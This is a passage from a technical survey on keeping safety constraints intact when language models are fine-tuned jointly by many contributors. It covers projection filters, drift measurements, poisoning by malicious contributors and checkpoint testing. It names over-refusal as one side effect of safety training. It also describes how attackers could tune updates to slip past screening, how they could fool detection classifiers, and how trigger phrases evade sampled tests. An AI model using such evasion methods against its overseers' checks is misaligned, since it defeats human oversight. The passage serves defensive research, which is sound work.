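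The drawback is that the strictest stakeholder has the most say, and there may be no acceptable model at all. If the hospitals needed at least 60%, no value of x would satisfy both networks. Each new member can shrink the acceptable region. A hostile member could also block training by inventing an impossible constraint, and the server might be unable to distinguish it from an honest but strict member. Still, as long as the other vetoes remain in force and the tests are accurate, a false veto can hold the model back but can't push it past anyone else's limit.

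A softer option is to train for the benefit of whichever group is worst off. *APPA* (2026) studied this in federated reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which several groups train one language model to produce answers they prefer. Averaging the groups' scores served the worst-off group poorly, while optimising only the lowest score reduced overall alignment. Giving more weight to groups that had been doing badly improved the worst-off group's alignment by up to 28% over averaging, and in most settings led to better overall alignment than optimising only the lowest score. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise found that adaptive weights helped the worst-served groups without reducing overall performance. But a better score for the worst-off group doesn't guarantee that the model meets that group's limit.

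### Shared tolerances

If no model satisfies everyone, the stakeholders can agree to let the model violate each constraint by up to ε, so that Cᵢ(θ) ≤ ε for every stakeholder i. If the hospitals want the model to answer at least 60% of the questions and the schools want it to answer at most 40%, the smallest workable ε is 10 percentage points, and the model answers 50%.

Tolerances reward exaggeration. If the school network claimed that its maximum was 20%, the smallest workable ε would be 20 points and the model would answer 40% of the questions, which is the schools' true limit and 20 points less than the hospitals need. Tolerances also work badly for outright bans, because a member that rejects all military use may not accept a little of it.

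### Separate models

The stakeholders could also share some of the training but keep separate models. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, have each contributor i minimise

(1 − λ)fᵢ(θ) + λf(θ)

where λ is the weight on the honest group's average loss. In practice the contributor has to estimate the group's part with a robust rule. With λ = 1 everyone trains the same model, and with λ = 0 everyone trains alone. In the example, λ = 0.75 gives the hospital network a model that answers 60% of the questions and the school network one that answers 40%. Both meet their limits, even though no single model could.

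The best λ depends on how much a contributor can learn from others and how much it differs from them. For the simple task of estimating an average from a few data points, Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues derive

λ* = v / ((1 + κ)v + dᵢ² + κΔ²)

Here v is approximately the error variance of the contributor's own estimate, dᵢ is the distance between the contributor's true average and the honest group's, Δ² is the mean of dᵢ² across all honest contributors, and κ is the aggregation rule's robustness guarantee. The formula minimises an upper bound on the error, not the error itself.

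One simulation had 600 contributors, 100 of them Byzantine, with v at about 11.2. No rule can have κ below 0.25 in that case. At κ = 0.25, the formula gives λ* = 0.80 if honest contributors agree, 0.59 if their true averages have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.33 if it is 4. With 150 Byzantine contributors, the best mix halved the error compared with working alone. But when the task is simple and contributors differ a lot, training alone can be better than full collaboration.

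Another design shares most of the network but gives each contributor its own final layer (a head). Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, use a robust rule to combine updates to the shared part, while each contributor fits its head privately. They prove that this removes the permanent error from disagreement, though errors from limited data remain. The proof assumes that one shared part can suit every honest contributor once each has its own head. That is plausible if stakeholders want different responses to the same facts, but less so if they disagree about what the model should learn.

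Separate models also take more work to check, because 25 models need 25 sets of tests. And they satisfy only stakeholders who care just about their own model. A member that forbids military use may object to any military use of a system it helped to train. Even if its model refuses military requests, another member could still use the same shared layers for military work.

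## Can a filter protect a constraint by blocking certain directions of change?

A server can alter updates instead of accepting or rejecting them whole. A projection filter removes the part of an update that would worsen a constraint and keeps the rest. Such filters have preserved refusals well in single fine-tuning runs, but they rely on a linear approximation of C, so small errors add up. An outdated filter can also miss much larger changes.

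### How a projection filter works

Let c = ∇C(θ) be the gradient of the constraint at the current model, and let d be the proposed change to the parameters. For a small change, C rises by about c·d. The filter works in three steps:

1. It computes c, usually from a few harmful prompts paired with good refusals.
2. It computes c·d. If this is zero or negative, the filter leaves the update alone.
3. If c·d is positive, it subtracts the part of d that points along c:

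d′ = d − (c·d/‖c‖²) c

After this subtraction c·d′ = 0, so the filtered update has no first-order effect on C, meaning no effect in the linear approximation.

The gradient surgery of Yu and colleagues uses the same formula. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to fine-tuning on data that contain harmful examples. The safety loss measures how far the model's answers to harmful prompts have moved from the original model's answers. The method also adds the safety gradient to every step, which pulls the model back towards the original. When a quarter of the data were harmful, a 4-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.2% under this method. Accuracy on the intended task was almost the same.

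Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, block several directions at once. They split the safety gradient of each weight matrix into components ordered by size, then remove the part of the update that lies along the largest ones. In three language models, the top ten components held 85% to 90% of the gradient's squared size for safety, but only 32% to 48% for maths or coding tasks. A filter can therefore block a few directions without affecting most of the learning.

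### Small steps around a circle

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, that must satisfy x² + y² ≤ 1, so it has to stay on or inside a circle of radius 1. It starts on the circle at (1, 0). The constraint's gradient, (2x, 2y), points straight outwards, so a filter that removes the outward part of each update leaves only movement along the tangent.

If each filtered step has length 0.1 and is at right angles to the radius, it adds 0.1² = 0.01 to x² + y², by Pythagoras's theorem. After 100 steps, x² + y² has grown from 1 to 2, twice the limit, although the filter's predicted change was zero at every step.

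The result is far worse if the server computes the tangent only once, at the start. All 100 steps then go in the same direction and take the model to (1, 10), where x² + y² is 101.

Smaller steps help only if the server keeps recomputing the tangent. The model travels the same total distance in both columns of this table, which gives the final value of x² + y²:

| Server recomputes the tangent | 100 steps of 0.1 | 1,000 steps of 0.01 |
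|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 | 1.1 |
| Every 10 steps | 11 | 2 |
| Never | 101 | 101 |

Recomputing every ten steps is as bad as taking steps ten times as long.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for neural networks. If the curvature of the safety loss is at most Lₛ, a filtered step of length s raises that loss by at most Lₛs²/2. On the circle Lₛ is 2, which gives the same 0.01 per step. Their bound for a whole run includes a gradient-noise term that grows in proportion to the number of steps if the learning rate stays fixed. The bound also assumes that the filter completely removes the conflict with the safety gradient, but in practice the filter blocks only the main directions, estimated from a single example of a refusal.

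A filter that uses only the gradient doesn't account for how far the model has already drifted. A better rule would require C to fall whenever the model is over the limit, for instance by keeping c·d at or below −0.1 × C. With tangent steps of 0.1, x² + y² would then level off at about 1.1 instead of growing, and aiming for a slightly smaller circle would keep the model inside the limit. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes a related method, which changes each update as little as possible to meet a condition designed to keep an acceptable model acceptable. But this kind of filter needs a measurement of C as well as its gradient, and that measurement is noisy.

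### The Alignment Instability Condition

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a harmless task can curve into directions that damage safety, even if it starts at right angles to them.

Their analysis uses the Fisher information matrix, F, which measures how much a model's probabilities for different answers change when its parameters move in a given direction. They assume that the starting model θ* is already as good as possible at a skill such as refusing harmful requests. Small movements therefore have no first-order effect on the skill, and a change Δθ increases the loss on it by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. If F is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, moving 0.1 increases the loss by 0.5 along the first and 0.00005 along the second. The gradient of this loss is zero at the start, so a filter based only on that gradient would have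 nothing to block, but F still shows which directions are sensitive.

If training moved a model in random directions, this sensitivity would hardly matter. In a model with a billion parameters, a random step would have only about a millionth of its squared length within any given set of 1,000 sensitive directions. But training follows the gradient of a task, which isn't random. Springer and colleagues identify three properties that together lead to damage, and call them the Alignment Instability Condition:

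- Low-rank sensitivity: F is large (at least λ) in a few directions, which form the sensitive subspace, and close to zero elsewhere.
- Initial orthogonality: g, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, starts almost at right angles to the sensitive subspace. The part of g inside it has length at most ε.
- Curvature coupling: as the model follows g, the direction of training turns into the sensitive subspace. Formally, ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ, where P keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace and ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

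To derive the drift, they treat training as continuous motion with velocity −g. Since g changes as the model moves, the motion also has an acceleration, ∇g g. After a short time t,

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½t² ∇g g + terms of order t³

Inside the sensitive subspace, the velocity term contributes almost nothing, but the acceleration term contributes a sensitivity-weighted drift of at least ½γt². The damage is half the square of this drift, or about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the drift by four and the damage by 16.

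For example, let x be the assistant's skill at chemistry, let y affect its refusals, and suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.1xy. At (0, 0) the gradient is (−1, 0), so training initially changes only x. As x grows, increasing y also lowers the loss because of the term −0.1xy, and y grows as roughly 0.05t². If F is 100 along y, the damage is 50y², or about 0.125 at t = 1 and about 2 at t = 2.

### Harmless data and the overlap score

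Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. They trained either all the weights or only a small set of add-on weights, a method called LoRA. Another model then scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful):

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | LLaMA, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
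| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

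Even the maths problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to more than 3.4.

To predict which datasets do damage, Springer and colleagues defined an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the change in the weights. (They first compress both ΔW and F, because the full matrix would be far too large.) A high score means the model has moved along sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but it didn't clearly flag the 100 instructions chosen to weaken safety. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harm. They suggest that LoRA changes which directions are sensitive, so the original F is no longer a good guide. That would be a serious limitation for any server that receives LoRA updates from contributors.

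### Is the damage inevitable?

Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable", but their theorem supports this only under its three conditions. They found the low-rank structure that one condition requires, but didn't measure the coupling γ because the computation would take too long. They also compared models only before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether damage grows as t⁴. LLaMA scored 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries or maths, slightly below its original 1.11.

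The quartic law also applies only early in training, so it doesn't predict how much damage a long run eventually does. Enough time must pass for the acceleration to outweigh any small initial movement into the sensitive subspace, but the approximation fails if the model moves too far. Even in between, the lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term of order t³. For very small t, that term can be larger than t⁴, so the bound guarantees damage only if the error is small.

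The proof describes ordinary gradient descent without a filter. In the chemistry example, a fixed filter that removes all movement along y keeps y at zero for the whole run. In general, a filter that removes all movement within the original sensitive subspace at every step also removes the acceleration into it, so the curvature-coupling condition no longer holds. Such a filter can still fail if the sensitive directions themselves rotate, as the tangent does on the circle. Springer and colleagues warn about this and say projections have to be "continuously updated", but their law doesn't give the rate at which a fixed filter fails.

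Some evidence suggests that sensitivity changes during fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that safety training made the safety loss flatter, while later training on harmless data made it sharper again in some of the final layers.

Still, a fixed filter can work if the boundary it protects is flat. On the plane, if the limit were x ≤ 1 instead of a circle, the original tangent would stay correct. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a fixed filter that keeps each layer's response to a set of harmful prompts unchanged. Because a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the filter can allow only weight changes that give zero when multiplied by those inputs, however large the changes are. Compliance with harmful requests stayed close to its minimum for eight passes through the training data.

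The result may not hold for other prompts. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same method in *ASCENT* for comparison with their own. On one model, compliance with harmful requests rose from 24% to between 24.5% and 37%, depending on the task.

### Refreshing the filter

Qi and colleagues also measured how quickly a filter becomes outdated. During fine-tuning, they re-estimated the main part of the safety gradient and compared it with the earlier estimate. Across four models and four tasks, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) stayed above 0.8 for 16 steps. But 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so a step at right angles to the old direction could have up to 60% of its length along the new one. Some of the apparent rotation may be noise, since each estimate used only 50 prompts.

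The method refreshes the filter every 16 steps and also takes a corrective step that makes the model safer. After maths training, this left average compliance at 7.3%. Refreshing every 24 steps raised it to 11.7%, while refreshing every four steps lowered it to 5.3% but also cut maths accuracy from 92.0% to 90.2%. These comparisons don't isolate the harm caused by outdated directions, because refreshing more often also means more corrective steps.

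The corrective steps matter because the filter, with the settings that Qi and colleagues used, leaves at least half of each harmful component in place. But the steps were much less effective without the filter. In tests on two models, the corrective steps alone lowered compliance by 13.6 percentage points and task performance by 6.6 points relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Combined with the filter, they lowered compliance by 24.4 points and raised performance by 0.9 points.

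The linear approximation was good for small changes. At the size Qi and colleagues used for the corrective steps, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in safety was 0.92. When they doubled the size, the correlation fell to 0.77.

Zhang and colleagues recompute the safety gradient at every step. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 harmful examples for five passes. Compliance rose from 1.5% to 95.5% without the filter and to 1.9% with it. When they mixed these examples with maths problems, compliance with the filter was zero, and maths accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 84.9% without the filter. The filter increased computing time by 28%, from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU-hours.

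Yi and colleagues also refresh at every step, but their method uses more GPU resources. Ordinary fine-tuning used 7.32 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, while their full method used 27.71 because it also runs the original model for comparison. A simpler version without that comparison used 14.43, but 11.7% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 4.4% for the full method.

Servers can save computation by refreshing the filter less often. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this for the opposite purpose, to keep safety training from damaging general abilities. Each refresh requires a gradient for every ability the filter protects, and the filter's first-order guarantee weakens until the next refresh.

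The results of Zhang and colleagues seem to conflict with *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which found no set of directions that controls safety alone. If safety and usefulness depend on the same directions, blocking them should reduce usefulness about as much as it preserves safety. The results may differ because earlier defences used directions taken from the total weight change during safety training, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the gradient at the current model. Blocking a direction may help for one step even if that direction doesn't control safety in general.

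### Filters that use curvature

A filter can also use second derivatives to find directions in which protected behaviour hardly changes, even over longer steps. *CrispEdit* (2026) does this to edit language models without damaging their general abilities. The same approach could protect refusals if the server computed these derivatives on harmful prompts.

The full curvature matrix is hard to store because it has one entry for every pair of weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its matrix would take about 560 terabytes at two bytes per entry. *CrispEdit* approximates the curvature with two much smaller matrices per layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For this layer, the two would take about 67 megabytes in total, but the server would still need to update them as the model changes.

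### Filtering many contributors' updates

These experiments concern single training runs. In collaborative training, the server would have to apply the filter, because a malicious contributor could skip it. The server would also need to filter often enough to keep its constraint gradient current. In Federated Averaging, contributors take several steps before sending an update, so that gradient may be out of date when the update arrives.

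Linear filters have one advantage when there are many contributors. If every update d satisfies c·d ≤ 0 for the same c, their sum does too, so the merged update also respects the constraint to first order. But the curvature error grows with the square of the merged step's length. Suppose ten contributors each send the same tangent step of length 0.1 from (1, 0) on the circle x² + y² = 1. Any one step alone would raise x² + y² to 1.01. If the server sums the steps, the model moves to (1, 1), where x² + y² is 2, whereas averaging them would keep it at 1.01 for that round.

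The overlap score has the same property. Ten identical updates have a combined overlap score 100 times that of one, so a server that scored them separately and added the results would underestimate the total by a factor of ten.

Filtering is harder when it has to protect several stakeholders' constraints. Suppose two constraints have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), and a contributor proposes the update (1, 1). Filtering against (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). Filtering the result against (−0.8, 0.6) gives (0.48, 0.64), which worsens the first constraint again. The server has to consider both constraints together, and in this case the closest change to the proposed update that worsens neither is no change.

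## How much cumulative drift has been measured in language models?

A safety-trained language model can lose most of its safety over several stages of fine-tuning on harmless tasks, with each stage doing only part of the damage. In 2026, researchers measured this loss in models trained on several tasks in turn and in models trained for a long time on one task. Others measured how much malicious contributors damage a jointly trained model. No published study appears to have screened every update against a value threshold and then tested the combined result.

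### Training on several tasks in turn

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal, coding, financial and science data, in that order. Each stage used 5,000 examples and took about 940 training steps. The safety score is the average of three benchmark results: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are and how free they are of social bias. These are the scores after each stage, averaged over five runs:

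| Training method | Start | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| Gradient surgery | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score by 66.5 points in total, but no single stage lowered it by more than 17.9. A limit of 18 points per stage would have allowed all five stages. With SafeAnchor, the score fell by 9.8 points in total, and a limit of 3 points per stage would have allowed every stage.

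SafeAnchor finds the directions in which the add-on weights most affect safety, and removes most of each gradient's component along them. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to a set of safety prompts. After each stage, a monitor measures the refusal rate and triggers 200 steps of extra safety training if the rate has fallen more than 5% below its original value. Finding the directions and filtering the gradients raised the score after three stages from 43.6 to 82.4, and the penalty and the monitor added another 2.8 points. When Guo and colleagues stopped updating the protected directions between stages, the full method scored 80.1 instead of 85.2.

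The monitor triggered extra training after three of 15 stages, and the refusal rate recovered each time. But the monitor measured only refusals, so it did not stop the overall safety score from ending below 95% of its original value after three stages.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, summaries of German news, and science questions, in all six possible orders. They tested each model on 240 harmful prompts after every stage. Ordinary fine-tuning left both models more likely to comply with harmful prompts than they had been at the start. The amount of damage varied with the order, and much of that variation depended on which task came last. This suggests that the final result is not simply the sum of equal contributions from each stage, and that a later task may undo some of the earlier damage.

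Guo and colleagues found that order mattered much less. Ordinary fine-tuning ended with a score between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders of their first three domains. The two results are hard to compare because the tasks differ and the *SafeAnchor* score also includes truthfulness and bias.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured the side effects of preventing the drift. They mixed 500 safety examples into each stage and trained the models on supplied answers that refused harmful requests and helped with harmless ones. Mistral's compliance with harmful requests fell to an average of 51.1 points below its original rate, but its refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by 53.4 points on one benchmark. When they instead trained the model to keep its original output probabilities on those examples, compliance fell by 5.4 points and unnecessary refusals rose by 5.1. A constraint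 on harmful compliance alone would favour the first method, even though it made the assistant much less useful.

### Selecting training examples by gradient size

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, screened individual training examples. Their method computes the length of each example's gradient and keeps the 20% of each batch closest to the median, after discarding examples with an unusually high or low loss. They trained three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, maths problems, medical questions and reading comprehension. This table gives the rate of compliance with 520 harmful requests, averaged over the four stages:

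| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Selection helped LLaMA least. Its compliance fell by a factor of 2.4, compared with 3.6 for Qwen2.5, and its average task performance was no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Task order may be part of the reason, because LLaMA's compliance was 1.0% or less in two other orders. Selection also lengthened training by about 51%.

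The examples with the largest gradients were mostly harmless ones with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. Bach and colleagues think these examples do damage because the model normally gives longer answers, so learning to be brief requires large changes.

They also tested gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length and so resembles a size limit on updates. Halving the usual limit lowered Qwen2.5's average compliance only from 36.7% to 31.2%, and a limit five times stricter gave 32.4%. This is weak evidence against size limits in general, because the training algorithm, AdamW, rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, so shorter gradients do not necessarily mean smaller changes to the model.

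The main results are averages over four stages, so they don't show whether drift kept growing. The standard deviation for LLaMA under ordinary fine-tuning was 22.5 points, mostly because of differences between stages.

### Training longer on the same data

Zhang and colleagues measured safety at several points in a long run on the same data. They fine-tuned three models for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on explicitly harmful answers, maths problems or database code. The last column gives the result for DeepAlign, the most effective of four earlier defences they tested, which limits changes to the first few words of the model's answers:

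| Data and model | Start | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 20 epochs, DeepAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% | 26.4% |
| Harmful, Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 29.8% |
| Harmful, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 25.1% |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Maths, Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% | 28.3% |
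| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% | 18.9% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% | 38.3% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% | 32.0% |

The harmful data and the maths data would pose very different problems for a server that screens updates. The harmful dataset has only 100 examples, so five epochs with batches of 64 take about ten steps. Llama's compliance therefore rose by more than nine points per step on average, which even a small test would detect.

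The maths dataset has 7,473 problems, so 20 epochs take about 2,340 steps. Llama's compliance rose by 13 points over those steps, an average of less than 0.006 points per step. If a server merged an update every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B, the average increase per update would be 0.17 points. The 1,000-prompt test from the running example could not reliably detect such an increase, because its standard error is 0.44 points at the starting failure rate of 2%. Yet the model would have exceeded the assistant's 5% limit within the first five epochs.

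All four earlier defences slowed the decline but did not stop it. With DeepAlign, Llama's compliance after 20 epochs of fine-tuning on maths was 7.3%, about the same as after five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues' filter did better. They report that compliance approached zero on all three datasets and stayed low as training continued. In their separate five-epoch results for the harmful data, compliance was higher, at 24.0% for Mistral and 12.4% for Qwen, but still close to the models' original rates. These results are the best evidence here that intervening at every step can prevent drift over a long run. However, the filter changes each gradient without measuring how the resulting step affects compliance, and each run had only one trainer.

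### Joint training with malicious contributors

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied joint training with ten contributors. In each of 100 rounds, three randomly chosen contributors trained a shared set of add-on weights for ten steps each. Honest contributors used ordinary conversations, while malicious ones used harmful answers. With no malicious contributors, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses to 90.8% of harmful prompts, according to a test that checks for certain text patterns. With two malicious contributors, this fell to 60.8%. On a stricter test, in which another language model judged the answers, the rate fell from 75.8% to 20.8%.

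The model's score for ordinary conversation rose from 2.72 to 3.18, so a server that tested updates only for usefulness might have missed the attack.

Robust aggregation helped little. With three malicious contributors, the pattern-based safety score was 51.7% under plain averaging, 51.5% under the trimmed mean and 60.2% under a version of Krum. The small number of participants per round probably weakened these defenses. When three of ten contributors are malicious and three take part in each round, malicious contributors are the majority in about 18% of rounds.

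The malicious updates were easy to tell from honest ones, though. Tao and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on labelled examples of both, using only the add-on weights in the model's first layer. When 20% of contributors were malicious, a version that judged each contributor's final update in a round caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged 4% to 13% of honest ones. The classifier became less precise as the shared model changed, so they stopped revising contributors' trust scores after 20 rounds.

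A second version avoided this loss of precision by having each contributor also train a separate set of add-on weights, which the server used only for detection. At the same 20% level, it made no mistakes. With 30% of contributors malicious, it kept the pattern-based score at 91.9%. But a malicious contributor controls both sets of weights, so it could presumably train the extra set on harmless data.

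The attackers in these tests were conspicuous, and the classifier had already seen examples of the same kind of attack, so the results don't show whether it would detect contributors whose updates each do very little harm. Tao and colleagues also compared the final models from different runs, so their safety scores don't show how the damage built up over the 100 rounds.

The choice of training data also affected safety when every contributor was honest. The stricter test rated 75.8% of answers safe when contributors trained on one collection of conversations and 53.9% when they trained on another. An operator that looked only for attackers would miss this 22-point difference.

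*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a larger group but did not measure values. It trained small language models from scratch over 200 rounds, with 20 of the 200 contributors taking part in each round. Malicious contributors replaced every word the model was supposed to predict with a random one. The server compared changes in the layers that rescale the model's internal signals with a record of each contributor's latest changes, and discarded updates that stood out.

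Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. For a GPT-style model, raising the malicious share from 0% to 40% increased perplexity by 28% under plain averaging and by 2.8% under FedLNS. Entropy, or how uncertain the model is about the next word, rose by 1% under FedLNS. Neither measure shows whether a model meets a value constraint.

Li and colleagues excluded attackers that imitate honest updates, the type of attacker most relevant to cumulative drift. They also reported results from the saved model with the lowest test loss in each run, so any later deterioration would not appear.

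### The missing experiment

A direct test would measure how much each update changes a value constraint, merge only the updates that change it by less than a set threshold, and measure the constraint again in the merged model after many rounds. *When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closest to this with its fine-tuning tests, but it selected harmless examples by their gradients and did not check that each update had only a small effect on compliance.

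The missing experiment could use the shared assistant from the running example, which starts with a 2% failure rate and has a limit of 5%. Twenty-five contributors would train a small language model for 200 rounds. In each round, the server would test every update separately, average the ones that raised the failure rate by less than 0.5 percentage points, and merge the result.

The experiment should include three groups of contributors, each in a separate run:

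- Honest contributors with harmless data, such as maths and code.
- Honest contributors of whom five prefer a more permissive assistant.
- Twenty honest contributors and five attackers, who adjust each update to do as much harm as possible while still passing.

Each run would need two comparisons, one with no screening and one in which the server rejects the same number of updates at random. The second is needed because screening also reduces the amount of training, which could lower drift by itself.

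The final test should use prompts that the server never used for screening. It should score each kind of harmful request separately and include harmless requests, so that a model that refuses everything doesn't look like a success. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models on medical advice, with the harmful share ranging from none to all. The harmful advice clearly changed the models' behaviour, but only in some respects, so a single overall score would have missed the change. Repeated tests of an unchanged model also showed how much apparent drift was noise, and the missing experiment would need the same control.

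The results could also show why screening failed, if it did. For T rounds, the total change in the constraint splits into two parts:

C(θᵀ) − C(θ⁰) = Σₜ aₜ + Σₜ rₜ

Here aₜ is the average change caused by round t's accepted updates when each is applied alone, and rₜ is the difference between that average and the change caused by merging them. A large first sum means that small harms have added up, while a large second sum means that the updates have interacted or that the curvature of C has made the linear approximation wrong. The experimenters would have to measure aₜ on fresh prompts, because an update that passes a noisy test may have passed partly by luck.

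Screening updates precisely enough would take a lot of computation. With 20,000 prompts for each version of the model, the standard error of a difference in failure rates near 2% is about 0.14 points, small enough for a 0.5-point threshold. Testing 25 updates in each of 200 rounds would then require 100 million answers, so the model would have to be small and its answers short. Measuring the final drift would take much less computation. If the merged updates added only 0.02 points per round, the failure rate would reach 6% by round 200, and a test with 10,000 prompts would show that it was clearly above the limit.

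## What does testing the combined model at checkpoints catch and miss?

Testing the merged model at regular checkpoints measures the total effect of all the updates so far, so it can catch drift that no test of a single update would reveal. It misses behaviour that the test prompts don't cover, and it can't show how the model will behave after the next update. In 2026, researchers built language models that pass standard safety tests but fail them after one training step on harmless data.

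### How a checkpoint gate works

At a checkpoint gate, the server merges a batch of updates into a candidate model, tests the candidate against the value constraint, and releases it or holds it back. Contributors train from the released model next, and users may receive it. If the server holds a candidate back, it can return to the last model that passed or train the candidate on good refusals until it passes.

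The gate works no matter how the harm arose. In the earlier examples, the shared assistant's failure rate reached 6% whether ten slightly harmful updates added up or two updates that were harmless on their own combined. Eighty updates that each added 0.05 points would also bring the rate to 6%. In all three cases, a test of the merged model on 1,000 harmful prompts would find about 60 failures, above the limit of 50.

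The server needs to test each candidate against a fixed limit or a fixed reference model. If it compares each candidate only with the previous one, quality can slip, as in the simulated approvals of medical software. Suppose the server tests every 20 updates and holds a candidate only if the failure rate has risen by more than one point since the previous checkpoint. If each update adds 0.02 points, the rate rises by 0.4 points between tests, so every candidate should pass, even though the rate reaches 5.2% by the eighth test.

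The parties also need to set the limit before they see the results, or they may relax it when a candidate fails. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a similar rule. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code lets developers choose how much risk they will accept but requires them to define it in advance, so that they can't adjust it just before a release.

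### What one test can show

A measured failure rate is an estimate, so the gate needs a pass mark below the limit. One reasonable rule is that the measured rate plus two standard errors must not exceed 5%. Under this rule, a candidate tested on 1,000 prompts passes if it fails on 37 or fewer. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 5% would pass about 3% of the time.

But this gate also holds back many acceptable models. A candidate with a true failure rate of 4% would fail the test about two times in three. With 10,000 prompts, the pass mark rises to 458 failures, or 4.58%, and the same candidate would almost always pass.

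An overall rate can hide a serious problem with one kind of request. Suppose the 1,000 prompts cover ten kinds of harm equally, and the assistant complies with 1% of requests in nine of them and 25% in the tenth. The overall rate is 3.4%, which passes. The parties could set a separate limit for each kind, but with only 100 prompts, the standard error is more than two percentage points when the compliance rate is near 5%, so each kind would need a much larger sample. Rare triggers are even harder to detect. If one harmful prompt in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the assistant comply, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including it.

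### Using the same prompts again

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes it easier to compare two versions of a model. But if those prompts happen to be easier than average, every test will underestimate the failure rate by a similar amount, and averaging the results won't correct the error.

A second problem arises when the server uses the test results to choose which model to keep. Suppose it has 100 variants of a merged model, all with a true failure rate of 6%, and they fail on different prompts by chance. On 1,000 prompts, they would average 60 failures each, but the best of the 100 would typically have about 42. A server that picked this variant would report a failure rate of 4.2%, comfortably under the limit, but the variant would still average 60 failures per 1,000 fresh prompts. A similar bias can build up over a long training run if the server repeatedly chooses models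 by their scores on the same test set.

The simplest remedy is to draw fresh prompts for each test and keep a separate set for the final release decision. If prompts are scarce, the server can at least limit its reports to pass or fail, which gives contributors less to learn from than an exact score.

### How often to test

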